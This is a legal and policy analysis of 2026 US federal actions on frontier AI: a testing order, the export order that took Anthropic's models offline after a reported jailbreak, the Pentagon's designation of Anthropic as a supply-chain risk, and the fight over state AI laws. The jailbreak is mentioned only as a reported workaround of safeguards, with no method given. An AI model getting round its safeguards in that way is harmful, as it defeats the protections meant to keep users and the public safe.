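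He signed a milder version on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for government access. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer would choose together.

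The framework is narrower than a general safety evaluation. A model that gave dangerous help with biological weapons but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside it. The order also gives the main jobs to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted. The Brennan Center doubts the agencies in charge are ready, because the cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff under Trump and the Treasury's expertise is mainly in threats to banks.

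The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials may do under that section, and another section preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The order also says that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue the government for violating that limit.

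The administration finished the framework by August 1 but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the trusted partners and any document identifying the framework's legal basis. It sued on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains the group's complaint that the executive branch now chooses, without any legislation authorizing it to do so, which companies may release their products.

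On October 30 the government answered that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list the government gave the group, which covers 60 pages and includes a seven-page document dated July 31 called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government says this document is exempt for several reasons, including that it is classified and part of the government's internal deliberations. The deliberations claim looks weak for a finished policy, because the Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies generally cannot use it to hide rules they have adopted. The classification claim will be harder to overcome.

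Keeping the test itself secret is easy to defend, since a hacker could learn from the questions, but it is much harder to justify hiding how long a review takes, who makes the decision or what a developer can do if it disagrees.

### The order that took two models offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and well before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used a different power to remove two models from the market. Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5, a version of Claude Mythos 5 for the general public with safeguards against misuse. Officials learned, apparently from Amazon, of a "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

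On June 12, the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's noncitizen employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, and did so that night. Its older models stayed available.

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and said the government had given it no detailed written evidence. The firm calls the order the first known use of export controls of this kind. The official quoted by Axios said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

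The Commerce Department's power over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so an export rule could apply to sharing it with a foreign engineer in San Francisco. The department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without first making a general rule.

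Anthropic could have made a serious argument that the order went too far. A customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends it questions and receives answers, but never gets a copy of the model. The department had generally advised companies that letting foreigners run software remotely does not count as exporting it. The government could reply that step-by-step instructions for breaking into a network are themselves technology, regardless of who holds the weights. That reply is plausible for some answers, but much less so for a recipe or a translated letter. The order covered all use of the two models.

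A court might never have reached that argument, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency's reasoning. The chemical manufacturers who overturned the quail test in 2024 won because EPA had not published its reasons. An AI developer could not easily win that way against an export order, and would have to show that officials had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the statute.

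According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), both models returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. Before then, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it did so at the government's request. Its CEO, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

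### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the government over military use of Claude. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead, but Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

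The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that on February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its limits.

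Hegseth never carried out the second threat, and it is uncertain whether he could have. The regulations implementing the Act let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were such terms. The government could have answered that the rule concerns matters like price and delivery, and that a supplier may not decide how the military fights.

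Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, which disagreed.

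| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| When Congress passed the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Whose sabotage it is meant to prevent | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a risk. The Pentagon based its case for the designation on a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. The official warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic had no technical means of accessing a model once the Pentagon had installed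 it. The day after Hegseth made the designation, the same official emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and that the government had not explained why those tests would miss the problem. This was the only point in the dispute where safety evaluations mattered directly. The Pentagon needed no special law to run these tests, because any buyer may test a product before using it.

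The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential in reviewing the same events. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during an active conflict. In September the majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

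The statutes' different wording partly explains the disagreement. Showing that "any person" might interfere with a system is easier than showing that a company is an adversary. But on the majority's reading, a supplier may become a security risk by insisting on contract terms the Pentagon dislikes. Anthropic says this gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, an industry association, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

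On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

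### What the contract was worth

The dispute also shows how little a government contract may matter to a frontier developer. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In February 2026, the month of the ultimatum, Anthropic said its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. The contract was therefore worth at most roughly 0.7% of its revenue, close to the share of its budget that South Dakota stood to lose in *Dole*. Google, OpenAI and xAI received Pentagon agreements with the same ceiling in 2025.

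A condition attached to such a contract gives the government little leverage over a company that strongly objects to it. If the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to submit all its models for testing or lose the agreement, Anthropic could have given up the agreement and quickly replaced the money. It did refuse the terms the Pentagon actually wanted. A developer may still value the work for other reasons, such as security clearances or the trust of other customers, but these are less reliable sources of leverage.

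The threat to Anthropic's other customers was far more serious. The company told the court in San Francisco that it stood to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most it could earn from the Pentagon agreement in a year. Lin found that no statute let Hegseth order contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The designation the D.C. Circuit upheld is narrower and covers contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work.

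A president who wants to influence developers through federal spending therefore has to set conditions that go beyond what the government buys. Those conditions are the most likely to need a statute, and they become constitutionally doubtful when they cover a company's conduct outside the contract.

### What a president needs from Congress

Even when an agency can point to a statute, the major questions doctrine says it must show clear authorisation from Congress if it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop EPA from using a little-known part of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity away from coal.

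The doctrine would probably not have defeated Biden's reporting rule, which required at most 15 companies to answer questions. A requirement that the government approve every frontier model before it goes on sale would be more vulnerable. It would control a large and fast-growing industry, and the administration would be basing this power on an export law while Congress was still debating whether to create it.

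The government would answer that courts should not apply the major questions doctrine strictly to national security. Each side could cite the Court's tariff decision of February 2026. Six Justices held that an emergency-powers law did not authorise Trump's tariffs, although he had justified them by citing foreign policy and security. But only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, while the others thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough. Congress has also given the president broader and more explicit powers over exports than it gave EPA over power stations.

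A developer may have trouble getting a judge to consider such arguments. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a claim that the president has exceeded his statutory authority is not automatically a constitutional claim. Lin relied on *Dalton* when she rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using Claude, although she ruled for the company on other grounds. A post on Notice & Comment argues that some D.C. Circuit panels have read *Dalton* too broadly, making it a barrier the Supreme Court never intended.

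All these limits apply to orders but do little to restrict requests, since an official needs no statute to ask a company to wait two weeks.

The law on informal pressure comes mainly from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. After a school shooting in 2018, she urged those companies to reconsider their dealings with gun groups. The NRA also alleged that she privately told the insurer Lloyd's she would go easier on its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring such groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's lawsuit continue. It held that officials may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but may not threaten companies with their regulatory powers to punish or suppress the group's speech. Judges distinguish persuasion from threats by looking at what the official said, what power the official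 had and how the listener understood the statement.

The result of applying that test to GPT-5.6 is mixed. The government had just forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to hear a request as a threat. But *Vullo* concerns attempts to suppress speech, and officials who wanted to delay GPT-5.6 because it might help hackers were not obviously trying to silence anyone, unless a court decides that releasing a model is speech. OpenAI also cooperated and did not sue, and a company has little reason to sue when it hopes for quick approval of its next model.

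Anthropic had a much better claim over the Pentagon's actions, because officials had publicly said they were angry about its views. A developer has a strong constitutional case if it can prove retaliation, but probably not if it only feels pressure to submit to testing. Even a successful claim may bring little compensation, as the NRA found when an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was personally immune from damages.

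### Whether this is licensing

The administration denies that it has created a licensing system. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. The case for early access is sensible, because if a model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and banks, the people who maintain that software should have time to repair it before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to Mythos for this reason. The June 12 order is harder to explain this way, because Fable 5 was already public, but officials who believed its safeguards had failed could reasonably have thought that waiting was dangerous.

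The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the government's approach amounts to licensing in practice, although no single step does so alone. The government asks developers to submit models, it has shown that it can remove a model whose maker did not cooperate, and the next developer in line waited for permission. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the result an involuntary licensing regime and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence.

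Others thought the order too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, praised its structure but regretted that it did not make testing mandatory. She wrote this a week before the government shut down Fable 5. Both complaints can be true, because a developer with no legal duty to submit a model for testing may still be afraid to refuse.

"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened between June 12 and July 8, when Anthropic could not offer its best models until the government relented and OpenAI delayed a launch until the government agreed. It is less certain that the phrase fits the system since August, because the framework is secret and outsiders cannot tell what happens to a developer that declines to take part. Two episodes in one month, one involving a company already in a bitter dispute with the administration, are not enough to establish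 a settled rule.

The comparison with licensing also favors the government in one respect. An ordinary licensing law has safeguards like those in *Freedman*, such as clear standards and a deadline for the agency, and Anthropic had none of them on June 12. Transformer called the arrangement "the worst version" of a licensing regime because officials acted after the release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and against a company they were already fighting. It accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight.

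Anthropic took nearly the same position. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided he disclosed the decision and a court could review it. A developer that fears arbitrary orders may be safer under a law that compels testing than under no testing law, because the law would also bind the officials who use it.

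## 2025 to 2026: Washington's attempts to displace state AI laws

While the White House relied on agreements and threats, three states passed laws that make frontier developers explain how they manage dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer of that size must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as its model helping someone make a biological weapon. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and it may not punish employees who report serious dangers. California's attorney general can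 seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has opened registration for covered developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

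Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditor will check whether a developer follows its own policies (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

None of these laws sets a test that a model must pass, but they can still make testing compulsory. In California, a developer that publishes a promise to test for bioweapons risks before each release may face a penalty if it skips a test. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) considers SB 53 a light burden because it asks for safety documents that every frontier developer already writes. The maximum fine for one violation is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject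 to the heaviest duties. Developers have more reason to worry about what other states will add, and about having to comply with all of the states' laws at once.

### What limits a state's orders to a company

The anti-commandeering doctrine doesn't help a developer that objects to these laws, because it limits what Congress can order states to do, not what states can order companies to do. The developer can invoke its own rights to speech, property and fair procedure, as xAI has done against California's training-data law. It can also argue that the state has interfered with the national market.

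That argument rests on the Dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has passed no law. Discrimination is easier to prove than undue burden. If New York required safety audits only of developers based elsewhere, a court would probably strike the law down. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 do not distinguish between developers by where they are based.

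Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can still strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona required cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there, mainly to improve its growers' reputation. The Supreme Court found this reason too weak to justify the expense, but noted that the case did not involve a safety law and that it had long accepted local safety regulation.

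*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such claims harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. The state imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost of changing their barns. The producers admitted that the law did not discriminate, but argued that a state may not pass laws that in practice control business beyond its borders. The Court refused to recognise any such general rule. By five votes to four, it also dismissed their claim that the burden was excessive. Justice Gorsuch wrote that weighing economic costs against moral benefits is usually for voters and their representatives.

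Bullock reads *Ross* as confining the Dormant Commerce Clause mostly to purposeful discrimination. This slightly overstates the holding, since six Justices were willing to keep some version of the *Pike* test for laws that do not discriminate. But the reading is accurate enough that the case against state AI laws is difficult. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that laws like RAISE impose heavy burdens and are unlikely to improve safety much. Bullock answers that this is a policy judgment, that New York's legislature reached the opposite one, and that judges are unlikely to overrule it.

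Developers would have a better claim if states imposed rules that contradicted each other. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to have curved mudguards. Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck crossing both states had to change its equipment on the way. The AI laws have not yet created that kind of conflict. California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York 72 hours, so a developer that reports to both within 72 hours complies with both. If one state required a model to refuse all questions about virus reconstruction and another required it to answer those of licensed scientists, a developer with a single national model could cite *Bibb* with some force.

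### The ten-year moratorium

Opponents of the state laws turned to Congress because courts were unlikely to strike them down. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill providing that, for ten years, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" existing or new laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with some exceptions.

The House moratorium was very broad. Goodman (2025), in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, points out that its definition of an automated decision system included data analysis that produces a score and materially influences a decision. She thought this might cover a city's system for deciding which buildings to inspect first. The moratorium also covered documentation requirements, so states could not have required developers to publish even basic information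 about their models.

Supporters compared the proposal to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing certain taxes on the internet. Goodman considers that law a poor precedent because it covered a well-defined subject and at first lasted only three years. She writes that a short moratorium on well-defined subjects might make sense if the federal government were ready to regulate in the states' place.

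Senate Republicans were using a process that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority, but the provisions of such a bill must concern federal spending or revenue. They therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42.45 billion scheme that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it.

Bullock explains that the final drafts offered states a share of $500 million in new broadband money. Only a state that accepted some of it would have put its existing BEAD funds at risk by regulating AI. This made the proposal much easier to defend, because a state could have kept both its AI laws and its old grant by declining the new money, and because Congress would have set the condition itself. But the option to decline also meant that the revised moratorium might have achieved little. The new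 money averaged about $9 million across the 56 states and territories, which California could easily have given up to keep SB 53.

Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The vote settled the political dispute for that summer but left unresolved the constitutional question, which matters to any later attempt.

### Whether the House moratorium was commandeering

Under *Murphy*, a provision that displaces state law must rest on one of Congress's enumerated powers and must be best read as regulating private actors. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* argues that the House text plainly failed the second requirement. It accepts that Congress can regulate AI, but objects to Congress choosing not to regulate while forbidding the states to do so.

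The essay compares the moratorium to the ban on authorising sports betting, since neither gave private companies any rights or duties. The airline law was also addressed to states, but the Court accepted it as valid preemption. The essay argues that the airline law differs because it belonged to a comprehensive federal scheme for the industry, so the Court could sensibly find a federal right for airlines in it. AI had no comparable federal scheme in 2025. The moratorium would have given companies some freedom, but only as a side effect of restricting the states. If a side effect were enough, the essay argues, Congress could turn almost any order to a state into a private right, and the line between preemption and commandeering would disappear. It adds that competition with China could not justify the moratorium, because the doctrine is absolute.

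In *Moratoria After Murphy*, written while he was a law student at Yale, Riggs disagrees at each step. He first argues that the wording settles nothing, because the Court warned in *Murphy* against being misled by how Congress phrases a preemption clause.

Riggs then argues that Congress need not regulate an industry before freeing it from state rules. No Supreme Court decision has struck down an explicit preemption clause because it lacked an accompanying federal scheme, and a legal right can exist without one. The First Amendment set up no agency, and the Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts without creating a federal programme to supervise them. Courts already use the Dormant Commerce Clause to strike down state laws where Congress has done nothing, as they did with the mudguard law, and Riggs reasons that Congress can surely do the same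 by statute.

Riggs also tests the supposed requirement of a federal scheme by adding and removing one. Federal law regulates gun sales in detail, but the Court still struck down the order to sheriffs in *Printz*, so a scheme can't cure commandeering. If Congress repealed the federal rules in a valid drug-labelling law but kept the provision displacing state rules, it would be strange to say that the repeal had created a command to the states. Riggs suspects that people who believe in the requirement are thinking of field preemption, in which judges infer from the extent of federal regulation that Congress meant to exclude state law. Judges don't need to infer this when Congress says so explicitly.

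His last argument concerns a moratorium that blocks only new laws. Suppose California bans students from using AI to write essays, Congress then imposes the moratorium, and Montana later passes the same ban. Students in Montana may use AI and students in California may not, so Congress has apparently given nobody a right to do any particular thing. Riggs replies that the airline law doesn't either. An airline is still subject to state laws against prostitution, even if they limit the services it can offer, and it can probably still be liable for charging passengers of different races different fares. The airline has a right not to be subject to state laws *about* fares, routes and services. A moratorium would similarly give people and companies a right not to be subject to state laws about AI. The House text blocked both old and new laws, so it would not have treated the two groups of students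 differently, but a future version might.

On the second requirement of *Murphy*, Riggs has the better argument where frontier developers are concerned. If the moratorium had passed and California had then sued a developer for failing to publish a safety framework, the developer could have asked the judge to dismiss the case. Nobody could have used the sports-betting law that way, because it kept New Jersey's restrictions on betting operators in place. His theory therefore still distinguishes preemption from commandeering, although Just Security would not accept where it draws the line. Under his theory, Congress may release private people from state law without replacing it, but may not make a state keep its own law in force.

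Two doubts remain. In *Murphy*, Justice Alito wrote that every form of preemption rests on a federal law that "regulates the conduct of private actors", and a judge could take this to require more than deregulation. The House text was also too broad for Riggs's theory to cover all of it. Goodman mentions a Texas bill that would have required state agencies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. A federal ban on enforcing such a law would stop Texas from supervising its own employees without freeing any company from regulation. That looks like the kind of interference the doctrine forbids.

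The first requirement is easier to meet. Goodman doubts that Congress can regulate, for example, educational software that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools. But the text she quotes covered only AI "entered into interstate commerce". That might exclude her example, but it would certainly include a frontier model sold across the country.

Riggs advises Congress to avoid the dispute by declaring people immune from civil liability under specified state AI laws, which would make the private right explicit.

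### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, without waiting for Congress to try again. The order called state AI laws a burdensome "patchwork" and directed several parts of the federal government to help remove them.

| Who acts | Task | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
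| Attorney General | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court | Each lawsuit needs its own valid ground |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | The list has no legal force |
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of Commerce | Withhold some broadband money from states on the list | Congress set no such condition |
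| All agencies | Look for other grants they could withhold | Depends on the statute behind each grant |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national reporting standard that displaces state ones | Its statute concerns telecommunications |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law on deceptive practices displaces state AI laws | A policy statement displaces nothing |
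| White House advisers | Draft a preemption law | Congress has to pass it |

The order could not itself cancel any state law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws, and a president's instructions to his own officials are none of these. An agency can sometimes displace state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. The president was therefore in a weaker position than the House had been in May. Congress plausibly had the power to impose a moratorium but chose not to, while the president had only whatever power older statutes had given his agencies.

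Those statutes offer little support for preemption. Bullock notes that the FCC regulates telecommunications services, which AI models are not, and that the Court's recent decisions leave less room for agencies to find new powers in old laws. Even Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption, thinks the FCC is "highly unlikely" to succeed. The theory assigned to the FTC is that laws against algorithmic discrimination force AI models to give false answers, and so require companies to deceive their customers. The intended target was Colorado's 2024 law, which covered only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require models to produce false statements.

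It was less clear whether the plan covered frontier safety laws. A draft that leaked in November 2025 criticised SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". The signed version omitted both passages. Bullock thought this reduced the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". However, Telecompetitor reported that the Commerce Department was to look for laws that compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. An official who shared xAI's view of compelled disclosure could easily put SB 53 or RAISE in that category.

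### The threat to withhold broadband money

NTIA had divided the BEAD money among the states and territories in June 2023. Two years later, the Trump administration changed the programme's rules and withdrew its approval for "non-deployment" spending, meaning spending on anything other than building networks. Bullock put the non-deployment funding at more than $21 billion. Under the December order, states with AI laws on the Commerce Department's list would lose access to that funding "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

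Congress may attach conditions to its grants, but it did not attach this one. It gave NTIA a formula for distributing the money and did not authorise the agency to withhold it over unrelated policies. In the order, the administration claims that a patchwork of AI laws threatens the building of broadband networks. Bullock finds this implausible, because a rule about what AI developers must publish has no obvious effect on a company laying cable. The timing also weakens the government's position. The Supreme Court often compares grants to contracts, and on that view the administration was adding a term more than two years after states learned what they would receive.

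A federal judge in Rhode Island had rejected a similar grant condition the month before, in November 2025. The Department of Transportation had required states that took its grants to help enforce federal immigration law. The judge held that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions.

States suing over broadband money would face obstacles that those states did not. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a claim that the agency acted arbitrarily would be hard to bring. In lawsuits under the BEAD statute, judges may overturn a decision only for something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state could respond that NTIA had acted outside the statute, but courts accept that argument only occasionally.

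### California's figures under *Dole* and *NFIB*

California is a useful example because it has the oldest of the three frontier laws and would be an obvious target. Its BEAD allocation was about $1.86 billion. Non-deployment money is roughly half of the programme nationally, and if the same proportion holds in California, about $930 million is at stake. The state's 2025–26 budget was about $321 billion, excluding federal money. The last row of the table assumes agencies also withheld every discretionary grant they could. Bullock estimates these grants are worth more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that state and local governments receive, and California has a little under 12% of the country's population.

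| What California could lose | Amount | Share of its annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Half of its BEAD allocation | $930 million, once | 0.29% |
| All of its BEAD allocation | $1.86 billion, once | 0.58% |
| A proportionate share of all discretionary federal grants | About $29 billion a year | About 9% |

The threat in the order corresponds to the first row. Like the threat the Court upheld in *Dole*, it is under 0.5% of the state's budget, and it would not recur every year. Spread over four years, California's loss would be about 0.07% a year. That is almost certainly too small to support an argument that the threat coerces the state as the Medicaid threat did.

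California would do better under the other parts of the *Dole* test. The condition was hardly clear, since a state official reading the 2021 statute would not have known that an AI law could cost the state its grant. The link between broadband and safety frameworks is also thin, but that kind of argument has not succeeded in the Supreme Court. California's lawyers would therefore be wise to begin by arguing that Congress did not authorize the condition and that the state had no notice of it.

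At 9%, the loss in the third row would approach the 10% in *NFIB*. The comparison is rough because some of these grants go to cities and counties, and the *NFIB* figure was a share of budgets that included federal money. Courts are also more suspicious of threats to many separate programmes. But Bullock expects most discretionary grants to be spared, since each has its own statute and Congress wrote none of those statutes with AI laws in mind.

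Smaller states could lose a larger share of their budgets. A state with a $20 billion budget and $600 million of non-deployment money would risk 3% of a year's spending, which falls between the two precedents, so nobody can confidently predict how a court would rule. Bullock quotes two conservative commentators, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued of the 2025 moratorium that California and New York could afford to go without the money but small conservative states with large rural populations could not. A threat designed to stop California's laws would therefore put the most pressure on states that had passed no similar laws.

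### The money since the order

The government has not yet had to defend the condition because it has not finished deciding how to apply it. NTIA was due to explain by March 11, 2026, how states could spend the $21 billion and which states were ineligible. Five days before the deadline, it postponed the guidance, saying it needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws was also due on March 11, and it was still unpublished when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reviewed the order after the Justice Department intervened in April.

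On June 30, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that guidance would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In early September the agency said it would take applications to use leftover funds for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). But it also said that further guidance on non-deployment spending was not coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). States were still waiting for that guidance on September 30, when senators pressed the agency for an answer (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

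So far the delay has affected states whether or not they regulate AI. Pope (2026), in *Federal delays are holding up $21 billion for rural internet projects*, found that state broadband offices couldn't spend the money until the guidance arrived. The delay is a poorly targeted way to punish California, but it helps the administration because a state can't easily challenge a decision that nobody has made. In the meantime, state legislators don't know how much federal funding a new AI law would cost them.

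### Colorado and Minnesota

The lawsuits have also departed from the order's plan. The order named only one state law, Colorado's 2024 law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). That law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI challenged the law in court on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24. The law firm Proskauer (2026) thought this was the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law.

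The order had emphasised the Dormant Commerce Clause and conflicts with federal regulations, but the Justice Department relied on neither. It argued that Colorado violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Bullock had predicted that the task force would find few good cases under the order's theories, and the department's choice suggests he was right. The equal protection argument is of little use against SB 53 or RAISE, which have nothing to do with race or sex.

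No court decided whether it was correct. On April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement with the Colorado attorney general's agreement, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law focuses on transparency and consumers' rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's case delays it.

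The lawsuit probably added urgency to a revision that was coming anyway. LexBlog notes that Polis had invited changes when he signed the original law in 2024, and that the legislature had already postponed it in August 2025, months before the order. EPIC, a privacy group, thinks the new law may leave xAI with little to sue over. The case was still open in the middle of the year, according to LawFuel, which reported that the pause on enforcement also covers the replacement. As late as July, a federal proposal on ideology in state AI laws still singled out the repealed Colorado law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

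The Justice Department did less in Minnesota, where a state law that took effect on August 1, 2026, bars companies from letting users make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI challenged the law under the First Amendment. On August 18 the department filed a statement warning that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but took no position on whether the judge should block the law, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The filing is in tension with the administration's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children, since Minnesota says it is combating child sexual abuse material. Bullock had warned that the order's child-safety exception covered only the proposal to Congress, not the lawsuits or the grants.

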